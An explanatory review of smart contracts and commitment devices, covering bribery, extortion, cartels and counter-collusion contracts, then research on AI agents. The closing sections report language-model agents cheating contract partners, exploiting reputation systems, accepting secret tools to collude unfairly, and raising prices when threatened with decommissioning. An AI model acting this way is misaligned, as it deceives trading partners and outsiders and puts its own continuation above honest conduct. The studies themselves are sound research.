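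Schwartzbach's resilient contract uses an oracle to settle disputes. Suppose the oracle is wrong 10% of the time and each side must deposit $100 to take part in a dispute. If the seller forced the buyer to make a false dispute, the seller would receive $100 nine times out of ten and lose $100 the other time, for an average of $80. An honest sale earns $100, so the seller has no reason to make the threat. The buyer would also refuse, because a false dispute would cost them $180 on average for an item worth $150. The oracle's mistakes help protect the buyer because they make a false dispute risky for the seller too.

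### Forcing rivals to charge more

Absolute commitments could also help a seller keep prices high. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) study traders who exchange one digital currency for another on a blockchain. The producer of the next block can already profit from a large order by buying the currency just before the trader does and selling it just after, at the higher price the order caused. Fees and other losses reduce this profit. Landis and Schwartzbach ask whether block producers could take more by charging the trader directly.

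It compares them to popsicle sellers along a one-way boardwalk. The first seller represents the next block, and walking further represents waiting for a later one. Suppose popsicles cost nothing to make, and one is worth $10 to a buyer at the first stall and 10% less at each stall after that. Without commitments, the second seller will cut the price to as low as zero, which would give the buyer $9 of value, so the first seller can charge only $1 to match that.

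Now the first seller deploys a contract with these rules:

- If any other seller commits to a price below $10, the first seller gives popsicles away.
- If the others all charge $10, the first seller serves the buyer in return for a direct payment of $10.

A rival who cuts their price still sells nothing, because the buyer can get a free popsicle sooner. If the rivals all charge $10, the buyer cannot get a better deal elsewhere. The first seller's income rises from $1 to $10, and the buyer's gain falls from $9 to zero.

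The equilibrium is fragile, because the rivals earn nothing whether they obey or not, and the buyer gains nothing by buying. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest charging the buyer slightly less than $10 and giving the rivals a small payment, or choosing one rival at random to receive it. They acknowledge that paying every rival would not work if there were too many of them.

The result also depends on the first seller committing before everyone else. A buyer who committed first could rule out paying more than 10 cents, much as Schelling's house buyer used a bet to rule out a higher price. The first seller would then do best to accept.

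In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach believed that nobody could yet carry out this attack, partly because the instructions available to contracts on most blockchains were too limited. They published it as a warning about what more capable blockchains might allow.

### Bidders against the miner

Users can turn the same method against block producers. Users compete for places in a block by offering fees, and the highest bidders get in. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) show in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* how one bidder can get the others to stop competing.

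Suppose a block has room for two transactions. A place is worth $5 to Ana, $8 to Ben and $12 to Cleo, and they all know these figures. In an ordinary auction, Ben and Cleo each bid just over $5 and Ana drops out. The miner, the paper's term for whoever produces the block, earns about $10.

Cleo can instead deploy a contract that bids two cents if the other two commit to bidding one cent each. Otherwise it bids just over $5, as she would have done anyway. If they agree, Cleo is sure of a place, and Ana and Ben have an equal chance of getting the other one. Ana is happy to have any chance. Ben prefers a 50% chance of a nearly free place, worth $4 on average, to the $3 he would gain otherwise.

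Ana can also lead the attack by threatening to bid just over $8 unless the others bid one cent. She would lose $3 by carrying out this threat, so nobody would believe it without the contract. The table gives each person's average gain, ignoring the cents.

| | Ordinary auction | Cleo commits first | Ana commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $0 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Ben | $3 | $4 | $4 |
| Cleo | $7 | $12 | $6 |
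| Miner | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $20 | $18.50 | $15 |

When Cleo leads, all the bidders gain at the miner's expense. When Ana leads, Cleo loses $1 compared with the ordinary auction, but she obeys because defying the threat would leave her with only $4. In both cases the total falls, because the lottery sometimes gives a place to someone who values it less. With these figures, Ben cannot lead the attack, because Cleo would rather pay $5 for a certain place than enter a lottery.

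The attack works best when the bidders' values are fairly close together. Landis and Schwartzbach proved that in large auctions with evenly spread values, it almost always works when there are up to about 53% more transactions than places. A leader can guarantee places to a few people with unusually high values, and not every bidder needs to know about the plan. On Ethereum, the attack removes only the tips that users pay on top of a mandatory base fee, which the network destroys.

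But in the model, the miner cannot respond. A real block producer could refuse very low tips, or commit to a minimum before the bidders do. The bidders also have to read and trust each other's contracts in the few seconds before the next block, which would be easier for software than for people. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that understanding these attacks may help predict how advanced AI systems with access to a blockchain would behave.

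### A cartel's records

Businesses in a cartel agree to keep their prices high, but each can usually earn more by secretly cutting its own. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) cites economists who consider this incentive the central difficulty of collusion.

A smart contract can deter cartel members from undercutting each other if it can read their prices. Suppose two currency exchanges agree to charge high fees, which earns each of them $50,000 a month. If one secretly undercuts the other, it earns $80,000 that month. If each exchange must forfeit a deposit of more than $30,000 for lowering its fees, undercutting becomes less profitable than keeping to the agreement. When both exchanges run on the same blockchain, the contract can read their fees and take the deposit automatically. It cannot detect a private refund to a favoured customer unless an oracle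 reports it.

The same contract may also incriminate its members. *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* (2017), a Newcastle University blog post about the work of Dong and colleagues, notes that nobody can delete data from a public blockchain. A price-fixing contract could therefore give investigators a permanent record of the terms and payments. The members could encrypt the terms or run the cartel in an enclave, as a Dark DAO would. But each member must be able to check the rules before putting down a deposit, so any of them could show those rules to the authorities. The 2024 popsicle paper cites Schrepel's law journal article *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (2019) on the legality and capabilities of such schemes.

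Some groups may not need a contract to collude. The popsicle paper cites research by Lehar and Parlour, who observed that Bitcoin blocks were not always full even when transactions were waiting. This suggests that miners may have limited block space to keep fees high.

### Rewarding the first traitor

Dong and colleagues built contracts to break up a cartel of two cloud-computing companies. A client pays both companies to do the same calculation and compares their answers. If the answers differ, a trusted arbiter repeats the calculation. The companies could save money by agreeing on a made-up answer, and the client would not notice.

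Suppose the client pays each company $10, the calculation costs a company $6, and the arbiter charges $25. Under what the paper calls the Prisoner's contract, each company puts down a $40 deposit. If only one company cheats, it loses its deposit, and the honest company gets the $15 left after the arbiter is paid. If both cheat and give matching answers, each earns $10, but either could earn $19 by secretly doing the calculation. So both do the calculation honestly and earn $4 each.

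The companies can restore their cartel with a second contract, the Colluder's contract. The company that proposes it, the leader, promises the follower a $2 bribe, and each deposits another $60. If only one company breaks the agreement, it loses this money to the other. The table lists the leader's earnings first, then the follower's.

| Leader's answer | Follower's answer | Prisoner's contract only | With the Colluder's contract |
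|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | $4, $4 | $4, $4 |
| Correct | Made up | $19, −$40 | −$43, $22 |
| Made up | Correct | −$40, $19 | $20, −$41 |
| Made up | Made up | $10, $10 | $8, $12 |

With only the Prisoner's contract, a correct answer is always the better choice. Adding the second contract makes the made-up answer always better for the follower, and therefore better for the leader too. The cartel's contract cost only about $0.42 in fees at 2017 prices. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023), a paper on comparing private sets of data, restates this contract as a way for two servers to collude.

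The client could offer a larger reward for honest answers, but the companies could always respond with larger deposits. Dong and colleagues therefore designed a Traitor's contract, which rewards the first company to report the cartel without requiring it to break the agreement openly. The follower waits until the leader has signed the Colluder's contract, reports it to the client, and then signs it too. The follower sends the agreed false answer, but also sends the client the correct one through the Traitor's contract.

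The client then calls the arbiter, who finds that both official answers are wrong. Each company loses its $40 deposit, but the client pays the follower $65. Including the leader's bribe and the cost of the calculation, the follower earns $21, compared with $12 for staying loyal. The leader loses $42. The confiscated deposits offset most of the client's spending, so it pays only $10 overall for the correct answer. A company that falsely reports a cartel has to pay the arbiter's $25 fee.

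A leader who expects betrayal won't propose the cartel. If both companies reason this way, they do the work honestly and nobody has to call the arbiter. Competition authorities use a similar idea when they offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses.

### When the counter-contracts stop

Dong and colleagues argue that the Traitor's contract ends the sequence because once the client calls the arbiter, a company's payoff depends only on whether it cheated, and no longer on what the other company did. This is true of payments under the client's main contract, but the companies could still change the agreement between themselves.

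Suppose the Colluder's contract also destroys both $60 deposits if the client calls the arbiter after receiving matching answers. In the paper's model, the client calls the arbiter only when something looks wrong, so a call after matching answers would reveal that someone had reported the cartel. The follower would then lose $41 by reporting and gain $12 by staying loyal, so it would prefer to stay loyal. To change that, the client would have to raise the reward by more than $53, and the companies could respond by increasing their deposits.

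The sequence can stop if the cartel's contract cannot detect a betrayal, just as a secret ballot prevents a briber from knowing whether a voter obeyed. The client could hide a report by sometimes calling the arbiter when there has been no report.

Collusion can also stop if cheating no longer pays for the group as a whole. If the client sends a random 15% of matching answers to the arbiter, two cheats would earn an average of $2.50 each, less than the $4 they could earn honestly. A contract between them cannot fix this, because it can only move money from one to the other, and together they would earn $5 instead of $8. The checks would cost an honest client $3.75 per task, whereas the Traitor's contract is meant to work without any checks. The client might also be tempted to skip them once the companies seemed honest, so having a smart contract choose which answers to check would help.

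Both solutions need an arbiter whom the companies can't bribe and who can recognise a wrong answer. They also assume that no outsider pays the companies to cheat. A client whose business rival might do so would need larger deposits. Dong and colleagues hoped to develop similar contracts against vote buying. That would be harder, because an arbiter can repeat a calculation but can't work out how someone would have voted without a bribe.

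## Whether enforcement favours good outcomes or bad ones

The Colluder's contract and the Traitor's contract use the same technology, one to hold a cartel together and the other to break it up. This suggests that machine enforcement is neutral between good deals and bad ones. The reasoning, step by step, is:

1. A machine enforces any terms it can check, whatever their purpose.
2. People who can make their commitments depend on each other's commitments can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as they could make sure of alone.
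3. Some of those outcomes are good and others are bad.
4. Machine enforcement can therefore sustain bad outcomes as well as good ones.

The claim about conditional commitments may seem too sweeping, but game theorists have proved versions of it.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players submit computer programs to act for them. Each program can read the others before it chooses an action. In one example, two programmers decide whether to share their disk space. Both gain if both share, but each would do better still by using the other's space without sharing their own, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

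Suppose both programmers submit a program that shares its owner's space if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise doesn't. Both programs then share. A programmer who submits anything else loses access to the other's space, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

Programs can sustain much worse outcomes in the same way. Suppose two companies, North and South, each run a computer network. Each can help the other, attack it, or do nothing. Helping and attacking each cost $1,000. Help is worth $3,000 to the company that receives it, and an attack does $3,000 of damage. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, with North's first.

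| | South helps | South does nothing | South attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| North helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |
| North does nothing | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| North attacks | 2, −4 | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Without commitments, doing nothing is always the best choice for each company, so both end up with zero. If both submit a program that helps an exact copy of itself and attacks anyone else, they each gain $2,000.

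But suppose both submit a program under which North helps, South does nothing, and either company attacks if the other's program is different. North loses $1,000 while South gains $3,000. North still has no reason to submit a different program, because South would attack and North would lose at least $3,000.

That $3,000 loss is North's threat point, the best result North can get when South does its worst. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least their threat point, if the players choose their actions independently. Six of the nine cells meet this condition, including the one in which South attacks and North does nothing, even though both companies lose.

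In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues proved a fuller version for two players, which also covers outcomes that need a shared lottery. In one of their games, each player can fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, both get nothing. Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so without commitments each gets 2. Choosing at random, independently of each other, could give them an average of at most about 3.1 each, while a shared coin toss to decide who gives way would give them an average of 5 each.

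The two players can toss the coin without a referee. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the device adds the two and drops the whole-number part of the sum, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. One player fights if the result is below 0.5, and otherwise the other does. The result is random as long as either player chose at random, so neither can rig it alone.

Kalai and colleagues also let players refuse to commit. This doesn't protect them from extortion, because the other player's device can punish a refusal. If North submitted no program, South's program would still attack.

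Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any rival by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other commitment rather than on the action it produces. Tennenholtz's programs likewise compare texts, but this makes them fragile, because two programs that behave identically will punish each other if their wording differs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore studied programs that run each other rather than compare texts, which makes cooperation more robust, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

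These theorems identify the outcomes that can be stable, but not the ones people are likely to reach. They also assume that players can commit to any punishment the game allows. A smart contract that holds only a deposit can't attack anyone's network, so South would have to put the attack itself under a program's control.

### Coase's reply

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase gave a reason to expect good outcomes. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2002) summarises his argument as the claim that rational people who affect one another will bargain to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain from a change without someone else losing.

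If South is attacking while North does nothing, the companies lose $4,000 between them. If they helped each other, they would gain a combined $4,000. Either could propose this and offer the other a share of the $8,000 improvement. On this view, conditional commitments can sustain bad outcomes, but people who can bargain won't settle for them.

An efficient outcome can still be extortionate, so better bargaining can make extortion less wasteful without making it fairer. South could demand that both companies help each other and that North also pay $4,000. North would end up $2,000 worse off and South $6,000 better off. Their combined gain would be as large as possible, and North would accept because refusing would cost it $3,000.

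Bargaining can also fail because people hide what a deal is worth to them to get better terms. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the folk theorem to this problem by letting agents commit to reveal private information only under certain conditions. Machines might therefore remove a common obstacle to efficient bargaining.

### When binding promises make things worse

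Jackson and Wilkie tested Coase's reasoning in a model where players know everything about the game and can make binding promises for free. Before the game, each player announces how much they will pay the other for each combination of actions. Even under these ideal conditions, the outcome may be inefficient.

In the main example, two people can each contribute to something they both use. The first contribution is worth $4 to each of them, a second is worth another $3 to each, and each contribution costs the person making it $5. If both contribute, each gains $2. If only one does, the contributor loses $1 and the other person gains $4. Without promises, neither contributes.

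Suppose Ana and Ben promise to pay each other $2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and neither can gain by holding back. But Ana can do better by changing her promises beforehand:

- She promises to return the $2 that Ben would pay her for contributing, which removes her own reason to contribute.
- She replaces her $2 offer to Ben with $1.10, payable only if he contributes and she doesn't.

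Ben now expects Ana not to contribute. He still contributes, because he gains 10 cents by doing so and nothing otherwise. Ana gains $2.90 instead of $2, but their combined gain falls from $4 to $3. Ben could do the same to her, so each can get almost $3 this way. No agreement can give them more than $4 in total, so at least one of them will always want to undermine an agreement that both contribute.

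Binding promises can also spoil an outcome that was already efficient. Kalai and colleagues describe two people who both want something they can't divide. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, neither gets anything. Both outcomes in which one insists and the other yields are efficient equilibria.

Now suppose the person who was going to yield promises that, if they yield, they will pay the other person 4. Yielding would then leave them with a loss of 2, which is worse than getting nothing, so they are certain to insist and the other person does best to yield. But if both make this promise, both insist and get nothing. Jackson and Wilkie showed that some games with efficient equilibria have only inefficient ones once players can make binding promises.

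The bargaining procedure affects how efficient the outcome is. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that taking turns to make offers leads to more efficiency, of a certain type, than making them simultaneously. Jackson and Wilkie discuss earlier work by Kalai and Samet, in which players vote repeatedly on a binding agreement that needs everyone's consent. With enough rounds, the players reach an efficient agreement. Ana's manoeuvre, by contrast, works because she can bind herself without Ben's consent.

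### People outside the deal

Coase's reply also depends on everyone affected being able to bargain. Price-matching, an example from Kalai and colleagues, shows what can happen when some of them can't. If every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, they can all keep their prices as high as a monopolist's, even though each promise looks like a bargain for customers.

Suppose two shops each charge $500 for something that costs them nothing to make, and 100 customers split evenly between them, so each shop earns $25,000. Without price-matching, a shop that cut its price to $450 would attract all the customers and earn $45,000. With price-matching, the other shop's price would fall to $450 too, so each would keep 50 customers and earn $22,500, and neither shop has a reason to cut its price.

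Customers would gain from paying the shops to compete, but each would prefer the others to pay. The token holders who might have outbid a company at LobbyFi's auction faced the same problem. Chan and colleagues warn that AI agents may also cooperate at the expense of people who are less able to use the technology.

The same technology could help outsiders organise. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could use assurance contracts, which collect people's pledges only if enough others also pledge. Such a contract would protect a customer from paying for a campaign that too few people support, but customers could still hold back because they expect others to meet the target.

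### Do harmful deals have more to gain?

Even if automatic enforcement is neutral in principle, it may help unlawful deals more than lawful ones, because lawful parties can already go to court. Suppose people keep 90% of their lawful agreements and 30% of their corrupt ones. A machine that raised both figures to 95% would add 5 percentage points to the first and 65 to the second. Dafoe and colleagues list cryptocurrencies and the dark web among the things that help criminals cooperate.

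But courts are of little use to strangers in different countries who are trading $20 worth of goods. They may also be hard to use when parties deal through AI agents. Chan and colleagues note that agents are not legal entities, so someone may first have to show which person or company an agent was acting for. Lawful parties can still use a court as a backup if a contract contains a mistake, whereas a briber who loses money to a bug can hardly sue.

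In practice, criminals do not appear to have benefited most from smart contracts. Lending and trading through them are established businesses, while contracts that pay out on proof of a crime remain hypothetical. An unlawful deal may gain more from enforcement than a lawful one, but lawful deals seem to be far more common.

Harm might also be easier to verify than help. A program can check whether a website is offline more easily than whether it is well designed, and a person usually has to judge whether advice is good or repairs were done carefully. But programs can check many useful things, such as whether a payment has arrived or a calculation is correct. And some of the promises criminals need to make are hard for a program to check. Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that ransomware works better if the attacker can credibly promise to restore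 the victim's files. A contract could exchange money for a working decryption key, but it couldn't show that the attacker had deleted every stolen copy.

That gap could narrow. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system might credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas people cannot forget at will. This would let a company share confidential data more safely, but it might also make blackmailers' promises more believable. Whether a smart contract can enforce an act depends less on whether the act is harmful than on whether it leaves a reliable digital record, as votes and prices often do.

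Threats are cheaper than most promises, because someone whose promise succeeds normally has to pay what they promised, while a successful threat costs little more than locking up a deposit. Bribes that pay only for pivotal votes are an exception, because they can also succeed almost for free.

Victims can sometimes protect themselves by making commitments too. North can defuse South's threat by committing first to doing nothing, much as Ben kept his coin. Dafoe and colleagues argue that improvements in cooperation add up, while improvements in coercion will often cancel out, much as two chess players who both train harder remain evenly matched. They think this cancelling out applies best to coercion that merely transfers wealth, but that deterrence often restrains more destructive threats as well.

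This works only if victims know about the threat and can commit in time. Two large companies might manage it, but a shop's customers or a DAO's small token holders probably couldn't. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, expect AI agents to compete for the advantage of committing first. An agent might flood the network with traffic to block its rivals' commitments. Hammond and colleagues warn of a "commitment race", in which parties hurry to bind themselves and may end up with incompatible commitments. Extortion is therefore most likely to succeed where only one side can commit quickly.

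### Warnings from research on cooperative AI

Dafoe and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They hypothesise that large improvements in the ability to cooperate will usually be good for society if many people share them. They cite the argument about coercion cancelling out, and also history, in which cells formed organisms and tribes grew into states. But this history is weak evidence about smart contracts, because states have had courts that could refuse to enforce a harmful agreement. The hypothesis also barely applies to a new form of enforcement that only a few people can use.

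Sun and colleagues, most of whom worked at Flashbots or the Ethereum Foundation, were more concerned about who controls the enforcement. Many methods for getting AI agents to cooperate assume a trusted mediator, who might, for example, confirm which program each agent is running. An agent could bribe the mediator to lie, and the other agents couldn't prove it. Even when enforcement is honest, deals can be unfair, because whoever proposes the contract may take almost all the gain.

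They called for more research on using blockchains and cryptography to replace these mediators. Their own examples show that this doesn't remove the problem entirely, because block producers can still exploit the commitments they see.

Hammond and colleagues also worry about commitments made by mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders could no longer order it. A false alarm in such a system could be catastrophic. Human supervision may not be enough to prevent such errors. In 2003 an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it.

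A threat may be credible only if nobody can stop it, so a government that wants to deter its enemies has a reason to remove human control. The same conflict between credibility and control can arise in everyday commerce. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user doesn't support. Letting the user cancel would correct the mistake but would also make the agent's genuine promises less reliable.

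### Refusing to enforce some terms

The people who build a machine to enforce commitments can limit the terms it accepts, even when it could check others. Jackson and Wilkie expected institutions to develop such restrictions where private promises lead to inefficient results. Kalai and colleagues suggested commitment devices that can produce only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. Hammond and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds of commitments AI systems may make and in which areas, and cite efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

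Suppose a machine could withhold the benefits of a deal from someone who refuses or breaks it, but not make them worse off than if there had been no deal. In the game between North and South, a company's program could then stop helping but not attack. Each company's threat point would rise from −$3,000 to zero. Mutual help would still be stable, because a company that stopped helping would lose its $2,000 gain, but South could no longer force North to help for nothing.

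This rule would do no harm in that example because attacking is never profitable. If attacking were profitable, the rule might also prevent the retaliation that would deter it. An exception for retaliation would require the machine to determine who attacked first.

The rule would not prevent bribery or price-fixing either. Both shops gain from price-matching, and the property developer offers the three neighbours money without threatening them. To block these deals, the machine would have to check how they affect other people, which their terms may not show. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments requiring several parties' consent may favour cooperation more than those that one party can make alone. Requiring consent would exclude many threats but not cartels, whose members would readily agree.

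Hammond and colleagues also propose relying more on reputation, by giving each AI agent a lasting identity so that others can check its record. Reputation can also make threats credible, but to earn it an agent has to carry out some threats even when doing so harms the agent itself, and must then avoid being punished for them. A reputation system would help most if it reduced people's need for irrevocable contracts, which make threats credible even when an agent has no record of carrying them out.

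Chan and colleagues leave open the question of when the law should enforce commitments between AI agents. If a smart contract pays out on terms that the law won't enforce, a court might still order the recipient to return the money.

A company that supplies AI agents could stop them from signing certain contracts, but an extortionist could use a different agent and publish a contract on an open blockchain. The restriction might still protect the company's own customers, because extortionists would have less reason to threaten them if everyone knew that the company's agents could not pay ransoms. Hammond and colleagues make a similar point about states that refuse to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives to save more in the long run. A customer whose files are already locked might want an exception, but if customers could easily get one, extortionists would again have a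 reason to threaten them.

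## What AI agents have done with contracts and collusion

Most arguments about whether enforcement favours good or bad deals are theoretical, but researchers have also tested AI agents in games and simulated markets. Some of these experiments let agents sign contracts they can't break, and others give them a chance to collude. Hardly any do both.

### Contracts between learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning it earns nothing, so agents that learn to maximise their own reward neglect the river.

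Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added binding contracts to this game and four others. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. In Cleanup, the contract pays an agent for each piece of rubbish it clears. In most of the games, contracts raised the agents' combined reward well above what selfish agents earned without them. In the harder games, the agents did best if they first practised under contracts chosen at random.

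Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that selfish, rational agents will always reach the highest possible total payoff if a single agent makes the proposals and has enough contracts to choose from. But that agent takes the entire gain. Suppose two agents each lose 2 points if they both defect and 1 point if they both cooperate. The proposer can offer a contract that fines defectors and transfers 1 point from the other agent to the proposer on signing. Both then cooperate, and the other agent loses 2 points, the same as without the contract, while the proposer loses nothing.

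Letting several agents make proposals does not reliably solve this, because the total may then fall, much as it did in Jackson and Wilkie's model. A limit on payments could make the division fairer but might also rule out some of the best agreements.

### Contracts that language models negotiate

In those experiments, the researchers wrote the contracts and the agents chose only the size of the payments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the terms themselves.

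The game has two players, Red and Blue, who cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. A player uses a red chip to step on a red square and a blue chip to step on a blue square. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips for the green corner squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing. The shortest route uses six of a player's 16 chips, so two players who both take it score 70 points each, or 140 together.

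The players can promise to pay for each other's steps. Red might agree to pay for two of Blue's steps onto red squares if Blue pays for two of Red's steps onto blue ones. These promises are not binding, so a player who has already received help can refuse to help in return.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. On 20 boards both players could finish alone, on 20 neither could, and on 40 only Red could. The table shows the results without contracts. In a two-player game, the Gini coefficient runs from 0, when both score the same, to 0.5, when one player gets everything.

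| Model | Joint score (share of maximum) | Games in which both finished | Gini coefficient | Promised payments not made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Maverick | 97% | 95% | 0.05 | 13% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 82% | 0.10 | 1% |
| LLaMA Scout | 84% | 71% | 0.15 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 43% | 0.28 | 23% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 66% | 44% | 0.23 | 39% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 52% | 26% | 0.26 | 94% |
| Average | 77% | 60% | 0.18 | 32% |

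Players may have missed some of the payments because they had run out of chips. Broken promises explain only part of the scores, since LLaMA Scout broke more than half of its promises and still scored higher than GPT-4.1.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

- **A trading contract in code** lists the squares that each player will pay for. The game takes the chips automatically, and a player who has none left to give scores zero.
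- **A trading contract in ordinary language** consists of the negotiation itself. Another language model rereads it before each move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- **A points contract in code** requires a player who reaches the goal to give the other player an agreed number of points, up to 20.

Trading contracts written in code raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with contracts in code, 61% without a contract, and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but usually not enough for both players to finish. The players still had to trade for the rest, and those with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many trades. They often said that the contract already gave them what they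 needed.

Players with trading contracts in code made 38% fewer non-binding promises, because the game already enforced part of what they needed. The contracts did not necessarily make the models more trustworthy.

Who gained depended on whether the contract transferred squares or points. On boards where only Red could finish alone, contracts in code that traded squares raised Blue's average score by 68% and did not significantly change Red's. About half of these contracts gave both players the same number of squares. The points contracts were much less equal, with only one player due to receive any points from the other on 39% of the same boards, and on 74% for the two Qwen models. Red did especially well with take-it-or-leave-it offers, which earned it an average of 7.4 points more than it gave away. Points may be easier to bargain over than squares because a player can see at once how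 much a deal is worth.

Most models played each board only once with each type of contract, and always against a copy of themselves. The game has no third player, so a contract could not harm an outsider. Wyse and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of encouraging cooperation. Models played four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others, although all would do better by cooperating. In the contract version, each player proposed payments that depended on the players' actions, and the players voted on which proposal to use. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved.

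| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| No help | 7% |
| Reputation | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator who can act for the players | 70% |
| Binding contracts | 80% |

When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, contracts brought the total gain close to 100% of what full cooperation would have produced. Before the switching, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning received 114% of what it would have gained if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 56%. Contracts also did not remove the bad equilibrium, in which every player rejects the contract and exploits the others.

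### Promises without enforcement

Language models often break agreements that nothing forces them to keep. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract and carried it out over several weeks, while prices changed and food spoiled. In 16% to 90% of episodes, models cheated partners who were keeping to the contract. They did so even when the contract was easy to fulfil.

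Telling the models not to cheat, or adding institutional incentives against it, reduced the rate of cheating to between 2.8% and 13.1% but also reduced the models' earnings considerably. Someone who wants an agent to make as much money as possible may therefore have a reason to leave out the instruction, which gives the agent's trading partners a reason to insist on a machine-enforced contract.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated online marketplace, where agents exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being told to, mainly where they were least likely to get caught. Outside enforcement changed both how the agents reasoned about cheating and what they did.

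### Willingness to collude

Experiments on collusion usually test only one of three things: whether agents are willing to collude, whether they can sustain collusion on their own, or how they would use a smart contract. An agent may be willing to collude but unable to hold a cartel together. A group of agents may also keep prices high without outside help, but that is little evidence of what they would do with a smart contract.

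*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would choose to collude. Four agents played either Cleanup or Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which players put cards face down, make claims about them, and can challenge each other's claims. The researchers offered an agent a secret tool, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints, to share with one partner. They told the agent plainly that the tool was unfair to the other players, and the agent could refuse it without penalty.

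Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the offers for each tool, and many acknowledged in their explanations that it was unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every time. But when a more neutral offer didn't mention the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%. Claude had also refused two fair tools available to every player, so its earlier refusals may have had little to do with fairness.

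The instruction to maximise points explained some of the models' willingness. Without it, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still accepted every offer of the channel. All eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, behaved the same with or without the instruction.

A willing model did not always form an alliance, because its chosen partner also had to agree. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it picked Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of those cases led to an alliance.

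Zeng and Rudzicz used four small models to study what happened after an alliance formed. The allies worked together against the other players and pulled ahead. The allies were given hints not to challenge each other's bluffs, so their cooperation with those hints is weak evidence that the models could plan this. Their messages in the private channel are better evidence, because the models had to write these themselves. No contract bound the allies, so either could have betrayed the other at any time.

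### High prices with nobody to enforce them

Sellers can try to collude and still lose money. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price.

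Sellers who could message each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices. Their average sale price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 for sellers who could not communicate, though the margins of error overlap. But they made less total profit, $451 compared with $613. Dividing total profit by the profit on an average sale suggests that they made about 43 of a possible 150 sales, while sellers who could not communicate made about 79. They apparently held out for prices that buyers would not pay.

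Pressure from the chief executive had a larger effect. When a message warned the sellers that they would be decommissioned if their profit margins were too low, the average price rose to $96.26. Without that pressure, warning the sellers that a regulator was reading their messages lowered the average price to $86.24. With both warnings, the price was $96.16, so the regulator's warning made almost no difference. The regulator threatened to revoke the sellers' licences, but the penalty for a first offence was only a limit of five characters per message.

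Sellers might charge high prices without having formed a cartel, because they have misjudged the market or follow a fixed rule, such as charging twice what the product costs. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others. To test for such punishment, they copied a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price.

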